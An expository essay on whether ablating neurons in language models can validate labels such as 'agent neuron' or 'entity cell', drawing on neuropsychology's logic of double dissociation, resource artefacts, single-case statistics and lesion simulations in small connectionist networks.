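# Double dissociation and the validation of semantic neuron taxonomies in language models

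## What is claimed when a neuron is called a role neuron or a person neuron?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text, as lists of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of small computing units called neurons, by loose analogy with brain cells. Many researchers who study how these models work try to identify what individual neurons represent. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, describe "agent neurons", which favour the doer of an action, and other neurons for time, location and manner. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, search for "entity cells", single neurons tied to one person or place,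 and report one for Barack Obama. A semantic neuron taxonomy sorts neurons, or sets of neurons, into categories of meaning like these.

Researchers often support such a label by switching the neuron off and looking at what the model then gets wrong. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have argued this way for well over a century and have learned a good deal about how the argument fails. Whether a label passes such a test depends on what researchers mean by it, and a short name like "agent neuron" doesn't specify that.

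### The neuron and its arithmetic

The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and its layers update that vector in turn. Arora, Wu and colleagues define this vector, the residual stream, as a running sum in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block.

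It amounts to a pair of vectors. One detects a pattern in the residual stream and the other, as Yona and colleagues put it, writes an output back. The model multiplies the residual vector **x** with the detector **k** entry by entry and adds up the products. A fixed function *f* turns the total into a single number, the activation *a*, and the neuron then adds its writer vector **v**, scaled by *a*, to the stream:

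*a* = *f*(**x** · **k**), and the neuron adds *a***v**

Suppose the stream has only three entries, (1, 2, −1). The neuron's detector is (2, 0, −1) and its writer is (0, 0.5, 1). Multiplying the stream and the detector entry by entry gives 2, 0 and 1, which add up to 3. A common choice for *f*, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 3. The neuron adds 3 times its writer, (0, 1.5, 3), and the stream becomes (1, 3.5, 2). If the stream were (−1, 2, 1) instead, the total would be −3, the activation would be zero, and the neuron would add nothing.

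Ablation means overwriting a neuron's activation to see what changes later in the model. Replacing the 3 with zero leaves the stream at (1, 2, −1). Some researchers instead use the neuron's average activation or its activation on another input, and this choice can affect the result.

Real models differ from this mainly in size. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied one with 1,024 entries in the residual stream and 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 layers. This four-to-one ratio is typical, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, so a labelled neuron is usually one of hundreds whose outputs are summed. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer's summed output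 was not the token ranked highest by any single neuron in the layer.

Many newer models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated neurons, which have two detectors. In the common version, the model passes the first detector's total through Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the second detector's total (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). Totals of 2 and 3 give an activation of about 5.3, while totals of 2 and −3 give about −5.3, which makes the neuron subtract its writer vector from the stream. A gated neuron can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts, and a label based only on its strongest positive activations describes only one of these effects.

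### Four claims in one label

A semantic role is the part that something plays in an event. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", an example from Griffiths and Musolesi, the dog is the agent, the walk is the patient (what the action is done to) and the park is the location. Someone who calls a unit an agent neuron may mean that it responds to agents, that an observer can decode from it whether a word names an agent, that the model needs it to handle agents, or that the model uses it only for agents. One of these claims can be true when another is false, and each needs different evidence.

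The usual evidence that a neuron responds to something is a collection of texts that activate it. Geva and colleagues drew 160 neurons at random, retrieved the 25 text beginnings in the training data that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to name any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some patterns overlapped. For example, one neuron's texts were military and also ended in "base" or "bases". Now a language model often writes the description, which is then called an automatic label. Top examples show what activates a neuron most strongly, but little about what activates it less strongly.

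Selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a neuron responds to one category than to others, is a better measure, but it has to hold on new examples. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) selected the neurons most selective for various concepts in one representative model. The standardised gap between responses to a concept and to other categories was about 6 on the examples used to select the neurons and about 2 on new ones, and several concepts did worse than made-up pseudo-concepts.

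The searches for role and person neurons are more elaborate, but they also start from activity. Griffiths and Musolesi compute the principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most), keep the components on which semantic roles differ, and take the five neurons that weigh most heavily in each. This does not directly show that any one of those neurons responds to agents. Yona and colleagues run prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and pick the neuron that fires most strongly and steadily at the name. Their score compares this activity with activity on generic prompts, but not on prompts about other people, so it could in principle select a neuron that responds to politicians in general. They make the comparison with other people later, when they intervene on the neuron.

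Researchers test decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a category from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the model does not necessarily use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates with synthetic data that models can encode information incidentally. Griffiths and Musolesi treat decodability as the weaker of the properties they test.

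Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, also found that what a probe can read from individual neurons only partly overlaps with what the model uses. Their "neurons" are entries in a model's 768-number word vectors, but the lesson also applies to feed-forward units. They ranked the entries in several ways by their importance for attributes such as tense and gender. The ranking that gave probes the best accuracy with small sets of entries did poorly when they altered the top entries and examined the model's output. A ranking made without a probe, from differences in average values, did better on this test.

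Showing that a model needs a neuron requires an intervention. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models, set the top-ranked ones to zero and measured how much worse the models became at predicting sentences in each language. They first ranked neurons by an estimate of causal importance, calculated as the activation multiplied by the rate at which the prediction error changes with it. Zeroing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons reliably hurt English more in only five. They then ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more strongly they fired for one language, and each effect held in seven. Wu and colleagues call this a reversal, though on those counts the asymmetry looks to have disappeared rather than reversed. Their explanation still seems right that a neuron can be very active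 for a language without contributing much to the model's predictions in that language.

A neuron's selectivity still gives some indication of how much it affects the model's predictions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines words with more than one meaning, such as "match" and "light", and neurons that respond more to one meaning than the other. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons shifted predictions three to five times as much as ablating comparison groups of the same size. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The shifts were small in absolute terms at every model size.

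Neurons in LIP, a parietal region of the monkey brain, accumulate evidence while the animal judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reviews work in which silencing these neurons did not affect the judgement. However, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that inactivation does impair such decisions and that the animals then compensate. Transformers show a similar effect called self-repair, where later or parallel components compensate for an ablated one. Finding no effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron did nothing. A separate question is whether a neuron is sufficient, meaning that turning it on produces the behaviour. When Wu and colleagues clamped the most concept-selective single neurons, the output got worse and the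 concept did not appear.

The strongest claim is that a neuron serves agents *and nothing else*, because it also covers every other category. Researchers can test it with a cross-ablation matrix, a table that gives the effect of ablating each category's neurons on every category's test items. If the claim is true, the effects should be large on the diagonal and small elsewhere. Antverg and Belinkov show one way to measure the spillover. When they shifted 50 entries of the word vector to change the gender of Spanish words, the model got 49 per cent of words wrong. It gave the same word in a different gender, as intended, for 37 per cent of all words, and the other 12 percentage points were damage to something else.

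The claim that a neuron is exclusive to one concept fails if the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds or contributes to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity.

### What a taxonomy adds

Proposing a taxonomy means claiming that neurons divide into its categories rather than some others, which goes beyond labelling any single neuron. Finding more agent neurons cannot test this claim. In "The dog broke the window", the dog is the agent, but it is also the grammatical subject, the first noun and the only living thing mentioned. A neuron that responded to any of these would look like an agent neuron on most English sentences. Telling them apart requires sentences in which the categories differ, such as "The window was broken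 by the dog", where the dog is still the agent but is neither the subject nor the first noun.

The same difficulty arises in research on monkeys. Earlier studies reported number neurons in LIP. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* raises the possibility that these neurons belong to a more general system for whatever distinction the task makes relevant, such as number, colour or reward size. "Number neuron" would then be the wrong category for them, even though the recordings were sound.

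The same kind of neuron has also been classified by criteria other than meaning. Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons into six classes by the angle between the direction each one detects and the direction it writes. For example, "enrichment" neurons add more of the direction they detect, while "depletion" neurons remove it. Across 12 models, enrichment dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers leaned towards depletion. This classification is compatible with one based on meaning, since a neuron could be both an agent neuron and a depletion neuron.

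Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, go further and drop preset categories. They object that earlier analyses relied on small sets of hand-picked prompts, "implicitly assuming that the model's computations follow human task categories". They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, grouped neurons that repeatedly influenced predictions together, and only then examined what each group did. The groups they showcase include ones that promote a vowel after "an", choose between "is" and "are" after "there", close parentheses and multiply, but none for semantic roles or particular people. This absence is suggestive but not reliable evidence, because the method scores neurons only at the last token of a prompt, whereas an entity cell acts at the name, which often comes much earlier.

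A taxonomy of neurons also assumes that neurons are the right units to classify. Arora and colleagues grant that a network's concepts need not line up with individual neurons, which is why many researchers work with learned combinations of neurons instead. But they also found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, which gives the assumption some support.

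### The same problem in the brain

Neuropsychologists were working out what pieces of brain tissue do long before transformers existed, and they used the same two kinds of evidence, activity and damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) lists the functions researchers have attributed to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. They include episodic memory, novelty detection, spatial navigation, scene imagination, creative thinking and more than a dozen others. The paper attributes the length of the list to the direction of the research. Investigators typically started with a mental function and looked for the region behind it, as researchers do when they search for agent neurons, and seldom started with a region and looked for everything it did.

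Damage carries special weight in this field because it bears on whether a function needs a particular brain area. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe the usual order of work as first finding a correlation between activity and behaviour, then interfering to establish a cause. A single dissociation occurs when a lesion impairs one function and spares another. It may be a resource artefact, which arises when one task needs more of a capacity that both tasks share. A double dissociation adds a second lesion, elsewhere, with the opposite pattern. In a looser version, each lesion need only impair one function *more* than the other. The textbook example is Broca's area, where damage impairs speech production, and Wernicke's area, where damage impairs speech comprehension. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* cautiously describes the usual conclusion as "a relative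 functional independence" of the two areas, and notes that critics have long disputed the assumption of separate mental modules on which the inference classically rests.

In the language experiment by Wu and colleagues, the result depends heavily on the exact definition of double dissociation. Both halves, Chinese and English, were reliable in five of the 17 models, but a pooled test, which adds the two differences together, was positive in all 17. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese difference was +8.8 and the English one −4.2, so the sum was positive even though removing the "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English.

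## What does a double dissociation show that a single one does not?

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in his 1955 review "Physiological Psychology". He was discussing the finding that damage to both temporal lobes makes people and animals worse at visual discrimination, or telling things apart by sight. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), separates two questions that this finding leaves open. The first, localisation, is whether visual discrimination depends on the temporal lobes and not on other areas. The second, dedication, is whether the temporal lobes serve visual discrimination and nothing else. The claim that a neuron serves agents and nothing else is about dedication.

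The obvious test of dedication is to give the same patients another task, such as telling objects apart by touch. If they do well, the damage looks specific to vision. Teuber thought this was not enough evidence, partly because of Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley had found that destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever the damage was, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, while a rat could lose as much as half its cortex and still run a simpler one. The ability to run the complex maze was more vulnerable to damage, which doesn't imply that rats have a separate brain area for it. Touch might survive temporal-lobe damage for the same reason, even if the temporal lobes serve both senses. Teuber called this possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

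Teuber's remedy was a second patient, with a lesion somewhere else, who fails at touch and does well at vision. The failure is evidence that touch is not simply more resistant to brain damage than vision, and the success is evidence that visual discrimination does not depend on the area damaged in this patient. Teuber called a double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof" of specificity. Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, and later described the inference as "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

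### Two patients with opposite memory problems

The best-known pair of cases comes from research on memory. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could no longer form long-term memories of new events. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. This fitted the dominant model of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. On that model, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something else, which HM had lost.

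A second patient, KF, had damage to the left parietal lobe after a severe head injury. He could recall only the first of two spoken digits, and he did poorly with letters and words too. Yet he scored normally on a test of learning new pairs of items, which relies on long-term memory. The model did not allow for such a patient. Davies recounts that when Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to Tim Shallice, he told her this was "theoretically impossible". The case moved psychologists towards models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the store people use for repeating digits.

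KF's single dissociation counted against the old model because the model ruled it out. Chater makes the same point about reading in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003). Some patients can read familiar words but have trouble with invented ones, a pattern that some network models of reading have difficulty reproducing. A single dissociation can therefore be strong evidence against a particular theory, but it is much weaker evidence for separate components. KF might have failed at repeating digits only because that task is more demanding than learning. That explanation is hard to defend given HM, who could repeat digits but could not learn.

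Neither of these arguments depends on where the lesions are. Teuber's definition required the two patients to have lesions in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists dropped that requirement because they are more interested in the components of the mind than in their location. Davies lists three of the assumptions they rely on instead: that the mind consists of fairly independent components, that damage can remove or impair a component but cannot add a new one, and that all healthy people have the same arrangement of components.

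### One capacity, two tasks

Shallice named the problem of unequal difficulty the "resource artefact" in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). His example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Few people would conclude that the brain has separate systems for the two, because rare words are harder to read.

Suppose that two tasks draw on a single capacity, of which a healthy person has 100 units. The easy task needs 40 units for a perfect score and the hard task needs 80. Below those amounts, the score falls in proportion. A lesion that leaves 40 units lowers the score on the hard task from 100 to 50 per cent but leaves the score on the easy task at 100 per cent. The patient seems to have lost a component that only the hard task uses, although both tasks depend on the same one.

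With these two tasks, no amount of damage would make a patient score worse on the easy one than on the hard one. But Shallice showed that whether a patient with the opposite pattern rules out a single capacity depends on how the scores decline. Suppose that performance on task I holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task II gets steadily worse. Two patients with different amounts of damage to the same capacity could then score as follows.

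| | Capacity left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70 | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 30 | 10 | 30 |

When patient A is better at task I and patient B is better at task II, they show a double dissociation in the looser sense, even if they differ only in how badly a lesion has damaged one shared capacity.

The columns of the table give this away, because patient A does better than patient B on both tasks. Shallice therefore asked for a crossover between the patients, in which A scores higher than B on task I and B scores higher than A on task II. One shared capacity cannot produce this if both scores rise with it, or at least never fall as it rises. The proof takes three steps:

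1. A scores higher than B on task I. Since more capacity never lowers a score, A must have more of the capacity than B.
2. B scores higher than A on task II. By the same reasoning, B must have more of the capacity than A.
3. Both cannot be true, so the patients must differ in something other than the amount of one capacity.

HM and KF meet this condition. HM could repeat six digits, while KF had trouble with two, but KF could learn new material and HM could not.

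The proof works whichever task is harder and however the scores decline, but it requires both patients to have the same performance curves, so that a given amount of capacity would give either of them the same score on each task. If patient B had an unusual talent for task II before the injury, or has since found another way of doing it, B could outscore A on it with less capacity. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists differences between people before their injuries and reorganisation afterwards as possible artefacts, along with differences in resources.

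The scores also have to stay away from the floor and ceiling of each test. A flat stretch in a curve does not invalidate the logic, since a score that stays level has not fallen, but it weakens the evidence. If both patients get everything right on task II, the test cannot detect a difference between them, and if they get almost everything right, one careless mistake can decide who scores higher. The first example also has this weakness, because the patient's perfect score on the easy task hides the loss of more than half the capacity that the task draws on.

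### How large a gap is enough?

Shallice distinguished three kinds of dissociation. In a classical dissociation, the patient performs one task at a normal level and the other well below it. In a strong dissociation, neither score is normal, but one is far better than the other. In a trend dissociation, the patient does somewhat better on one task, but neither score is normal and the gap is not large. The 1991 précis recommends classical and strong dissociations because they minimise the risk of artefacts.

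Even two classical dissociations may not amount to a convincing crossover. Suppose that scores of 80 and above count as normal. Patient A scores 95 on task I and 79 on task II, and patient B scores 50 on task I and 81 on task II. Patient A is therefore impaired only on task II, and patient B only on task I. But their scores on task II differ by only two points, which could easily be chance, and the proof requires a real difference on that task. Davies therefore considers the crossover crucial and a normal score on the spared task less important.

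The same weakness affects the judgement that a single patient is "impaired here, normal there". Suppose scores are measured in standard deviations from the healthy average, and a score below −1.65, roughly the lowest 5 per cent of healthy people, counts as impaired. A patient at −1.7 on one task and −1.6 on the other then has a dissociation by the conventional rule, although the scores are almost the same. John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite, who developed statistical methods for single cases, therefore also required that the *difference* between the patient's two scores be unusual compared with the differences in healthy people.

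In healthy people, the gap between two such standardised scores has a standard deviation of

√(2 − 2*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the tasks. If *r* is 0.5, this equals 1. The patient's gap of 0.1 is then a tenth of a standard deviation, which is nothing unusual. A patient at −3.0 and −0.5 has a gap of 2.5, and only about 1 per cent of healthy people would have one as large in either direction. The test that Crawford and Garthwaite proposed, the Revised Standardised Difference Test, is more careful than this sketch because researchers usually have to estimate the averages, the spread and the correlation from a small control group.

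The conventional rule also finds dissociations in healthy people. If two tasks are unrelated and the lowest 5 per cent on each count as impaired, then 9.5 per cent of healthy people will count as impaired on exactly one. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* reports simulations of how often each set of criteria wrongly finds a dissociation in a healthy control. The error rate was high for the conventional criteria and low for those of Crawford and Garthwaite.

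Results can pass the stricter test and still not establish a double dissociation. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying action tool knowledge tasks* (2025) applied these methods to 30 patients with damage to the left side of the brain and 30 with damage to the right. One task tested whether two tools were compatible, and the other whether a hand and a tool were. Of the 60 patients, 21 had a significant dissociation, of whom 19 did better on the hand task and two did worse on it. One of the 19 and one of the two could be presented together as a double dissociation, but a ratio of 19 to 2 is also roughly what one would expect if the task with two tools were simply more vulnerable to damage. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, a test would find about three dissociations among 60 people with no real difference between the tasks, about half of them in each direction, so the two exceptions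 may be false positives.

*Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* extends this worry to the whole field. It argues that cognitive scientists look for strong dissociations, which are rare and "may very well represent statistical aberrations", and often ignore the far more numerous weak ones. On this view, the weak ones are evidence that functions blend gradually into each other across the cortex. The criticism is strongest when researchers have searched through many patients for a few striking cases, and weaker when the same pattern recurs in new patients.

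### When one score falls as the other rises

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, raised the more basic objection that a single process can produce double dissociations as well as single ones. They also objected that the usual reasoning assumes each variable affects only its intended process, an assumption most psychologists would reject.

Their first point is consistent with the proof about the crossover because it drops one of the proof's assumptions, that both scores rise with the underlying capacity. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, shows that a single module can produce a crossover if one measure rises with the module's output and the other falls. Caution, for example, raises accuracy but lowers speed. If a cautious person scores 90 for accuracy and 40 for speed, and a hasty person scores 60 and 80, their scores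 cross over even though the two people may differ only in how cautious they are.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed to look for a different pattern, which they called a reversed association. It requires two scores that rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. Three patients are enough:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 20 | 20 |
| Patient Q | 60 | 60 |
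| Patient R | 80 | 40 |

Both scores rise from patient P to patient Q, but from Q to R the first rises and the second falls. Suppose both scores depend on a single process, and each is monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction as the process becomes more efficient. Then, whenever both scores change, they must either always move in the same direction or always move in opposite directions. The three patients show both patterns, so a single process of this kind cannot explain their scores.

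This argument requires two measures. Researchers often report a crossover when they vary two conditions but take only one measure, for example when a drug speeds up responses to faces and slows down responses to words. Henson shows that a single module can also produce this pattern if its output rises with its input over some ranges and falls over others.

A reversed association shows that there is more than one process. Dunn and Kirsner also held that it can occur only when the processes are functionally independent, so that the level of one does not fix the level of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij gave a counterexample in *Beyond Existence* (2003). Suppose the score on task I is the sum of two processes, *p*₁ + *p*₂, and the score on task II is just *p*₁. Suppose also that the first process determines the second, with *p*₂ = −*p*₁², so the score on task I is *p*₁ − *p*₁². As *p*₁ goes from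 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, the score on task II rises throughout, while the score on task I goes from about 0.19 to 0.25 and back to 0.19. This is a reversed association, even though the processes are not functionally independent.

Kadlec and van Rooij also showed that the simpler crossover is enough to rule out a single process if greater efficiency of any process raises both scores and the processes rise and fall together. For one capacity, these conditions reduce to the assumption in Shallice's argument. That assumption is usually reasonable in lesion studies, since brain damage seldom makes people better at a task, but researchers have to defend it for each pair of measures, and it would fail for accuracy and speed.

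### What the inference can establish

Even a perfect crossover leaves open whether each task has a component of its own. In 2003 the journal *Cortex* published an editorial by Dunn and Kirsner, *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, with a series of commentaries. In one of them, Chater imagines two tasks that share all their machinery except for one tiny component each. Damage to either component can abolish one task and leave the other untouched, so the double dissociation can be as extreme as one likes. Chater compares this to allergies. Some people can eat peanuts but not prawns, and others the reverse, yet nobody has separate digestive systems for the two foods.

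A double dissociation can occur without either task having even a tiny component of its own. Davies describes a system in which two tasks use the same two modules, but to different degrees. Suppose that each module has 100 units when healthy. Task I needs 80 units of module 1 and 40 of module 2, and task II needs 40 units of module 1 and 80 of module 2. A lesion that reduces module 1 to 50 units impairs task I and spares task II. An equal lesion to module 2 does the reverse, so the patients cross over completely. The system does have two modules that damage can affect separately, but neither is dedicated to either task.

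Chater adds a case in which the two tasks may not differ in how much they normally use each part of the system. A right-handed person stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. After an injury to the right hand, this person can pick fruit with the left hand but cannot write. After an injury to the legs, the person can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. The dissociation comes from the alternatives available after the injury, so it provides little evidence about how the healthy body divides up the work.

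Shallice pointed out that a double dissociation can occur without separate modules. Damage to the visual system can leave one patient blind at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field and another blind at 15 degrees, with each seeing normally where the other cannot. These patients form a double dissociation, but the cells for the two locations belong to one continuous map of the visual field.

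So a crossover is good evidence that damage can affect at least two things separately, as long as its assumptions hold. It is weaker evidence for separate modules, and weaker still for modules that each serve only one function. If ablating one set of neurons mainly harms the model's handling of agents, and ablating another mainly harms its handling of locations, both sets might still contribute to both abilities, as the two modules do in Davies's example.

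In *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001), Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone argued that the search for dissociations assumes modules from the start. Researchers look for pure cases, in which damage has affected only one module, but their theories disagree about what makes a case pure. As the theories compete, the list of reasons for excluding patients grows and the proposed modules split into ever smaller ones. If researchers respond to every failure to find a clean dissociation by looking for a purer case, no result could count against modularity.

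Davies, who co-wrote *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2003) with Max Coltheart, replies that the critics are attacking a rule that hardly anyone follows. No science can deduce a theory from its evidence, and neuropsychologists do not need a special logic for doing so. They compare explanations and prefer the one that best fits the patient data and everything else they know. A double dissociation can favor one theory over another, as the one between HM and KF did, without proving either. The memory researcher Alan Baddeley took a similar view in his 2003 commentary, "Double dissociations: not magic, but still useful".

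This seems a fair account of good practice, and it answers the charge that the inference is invalid. It answers Van Orden and his colleagues less well, because comparing explanations is only useful if researchers take the non-modular ones seriously. Information from outside the behavioural tests can help. Davies argues that knowing where the lesions are, a requirement of Teuber's that his successors dropped, can make a double dissociation more informative about competing theories of the mind. Computer simulations of damaged networks have also added to the explanations that a modular theory has to improve on.

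## Can damage mimic a separation that is not there?

Nobody knows beforehand how a patient's brain divides up its work, so a wrong inference from damage can go unnoticed for decades. Inferences about artificial networks are easier to check because researchers know how they built them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have damaged small networks, applied the usual reasoning to the resulting errors, and compared their conclusions with the networks' actual structure. They may infer that two abilities depend on separate parts when the network has no such parts, or they may find a real division but mislabel it.

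### Opposite deficits from one reading network

After brain damage, a patient known as PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, could read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. A difference in severity cannot explain this crossover, in which each patient did better than the other on one kind of word. The crossover suggests, but does not prove, that different parts of the brain handle concrete and abstract words.

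Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found opposite deficits of this kind in a network that had no such parts. According to Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network had 32 input units for letters, 98 units for features of meaning and 61 output units for speech sounds. One hidden layer of 10 units connected the letters to the meanings, and another connected the meanings to the speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units also exchanged signals with the meaning units over several cycles, which could turn a nearly correct pattern of features into the correct one. Plaut used a version trained on 40 words. All the words used the same units, but the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

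Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed concrete words. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, explain this by the number of features in each word's meaning. If damage near the letters garbles part of the meaning of "cat", enough features remain for the clean-up connections to restore the rest. An abstract word such as "plea" has few features, so it depends more on an accurate signal from the letters. Concrete words rely more on the clean-up connections, so losing those connections harms them more.

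So the network is a working example of the system Davies described, in which two tasks use the same two components to different degrees. Whether Plaut's title is accurate depends on whether the two lesion sites count as modules. Bullinaria thinks this is the only point in dispute, and suggests that everyone would be less confused if they stopped using the word "module".

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried a simpler design without hidden layers or separate clean-up units. They connected letter units directly to 113 meaning units, which they also connected to each other. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each network, and randomly removed 10 to 80 per cent of one set of connections. Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more. Damage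 to the connections between letter and meaning units usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse.

By the usual logic, those exceptions amount to a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. But Malharin and colleagues counted a dissociation in any copy whose error was larger for one kind of word, however small the difference, so some of these dissociations may be only what Shallice called trends.

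### A thousand lesions of the same size

Plaut had also warned that lesions of equal severity can have quite different effects, which makes single cases hard to interpret. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) showed how much those effects can vary. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses, both regular ("house", "houses") and irregular ("mouse", "mice"). All the words went through the same connections. They then damaged one trained network in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3 per cent of its connections.

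Most of these lesions caused a moderate loss, and a few caused very little or a great deal, so the scores for each kind of word formed a lopsided bell curve. Scores on different kinds of word were correlated, but loosely enough that some lesions spared irregular nouns and harmed regular verbs while others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett could therefore pick pairs of lesions that formed a double dissociation, although every lesion was the same size and the network had only one route. They compare this with a neurologist's experience in an emergency ward, where most patients with head injuries have no interesting pattern of symptoms and the unusual ones are those described in journals.

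Small tests make extreme scores more likely. The undamaged network formed only 20 of its 26 irregular plurals correctly, so each of those words was worth 5 percentage points. If each word independently has a 70 per cent chance of surviving a lesion, the average lesion spares 14 words, but across 1,065 lesions the most words spared would probably be 19 or 20 and the fewest about 7. A researcher who saw only those two cases would report scores of at least 95 per cent and about 35 per cent, and could not know that the damage was equally severe.

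None of this refutes the proof about crossovers. Two of these lesions do differ in something other than severity, because they removed different connections, and those connections happened to matter for different words. It would be a mistake to assume that the connections matter for irregular nouns *as a category*. Researchers can check this by testing new words from the same category, since an accident that affected 13 particular words should not extend to others. They can also repeat the damage. As Juola and Plunkett point out, lesioning the same network many times lets researchers describe the results by averages instead of striking cases. Plaut's main result was of this kind, because it described the typical effect of each lesion site.

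### Do the effects disappear in larger networks?

Bullinaria and Chater argued in 1995 that many double dissociations in networks are artefacts of small size. When they damaged small networks, they found dissociations in both directions. As the networks became larger and spread processing over more units, only one direction remained, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones.

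Bullinaria explains the effect by how much each hidden unit contributes to an output. An output unit adds up the signals it receives, and in these simulations it counts as correctly "on" if the total is at least 2.2. Regular items usually end training with larger totals than irregular ones, because many similar examples push the connections in the same direction. Imagine a very small network with three hidden units, where a regular item has a total of 6 and an irregular item a total of 3:

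| Unit removed | Total for the regular item | Total for the irregular item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 − 5 + 2 = 6 | 0.3 + 1.7 + 1 = 3 |
| Unit 1 | −5 + 2 = −3 | 1.7 + 1 = 2.7 |
| Unit 2 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 |

Removing unit 1 makes the regular item fail and spares the irregular one, and removing unit 2 does the reverse. This happens because unit 1's contribution to the regular item, 9, is larger than that item's total. In a large network with thousands of small contributions, random damage shrinks every total roughly in proportion. The irregular item then fails once about 27 per cent of the contributions are gone, and the regular item only at about 63 per cent, so no amount of such damage makes the regular item fail first.

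In Bullinaria's simulations, a network with 30 hidden units still had many contributions larger than the total, while one with 100 had very few. He concluded that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times more hidden units than its task requires before such artefacts disappear.

This reply probably accounts for much of what Juola and Plunkett found. Their network had 200 hidden units for 3,226 inflected words, and they chose to damage it at the stage of training when its overall performance was worst. Losing 3 per cent of the connections could impair it severely, which suggests that some individual connections contributed a great deal.

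The reply does not refute Plaut's result, because his two sites contributed to the two kinds of word in systematically different ways, and adding units would not obviously change that. But it may explain why, according to Malharin and colleagues, damage to either site occasionally produced the deficit more typical of damage to the other. Each hidden layer had only 10 units, so a small-scale artefact would be expected to produce roughly this pattern.

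It is also unclear how far the argument should reassure researchers who study language models. These models are enormous by the standards of the 1990s, but the argument concerns *random* damage to units that each contribute little. Researchers searching for an agent neuron or an entity cell hope to find a single unit whose contribution is large enough to matter by itself. Bullinaria treats a unit that acts as a module in its own right as an artefact, but for these researchers it would be a discovery. The size of the network is a poor guide to whether a particular unit acts this way, and the unit's contribution relative to the total is a better one.

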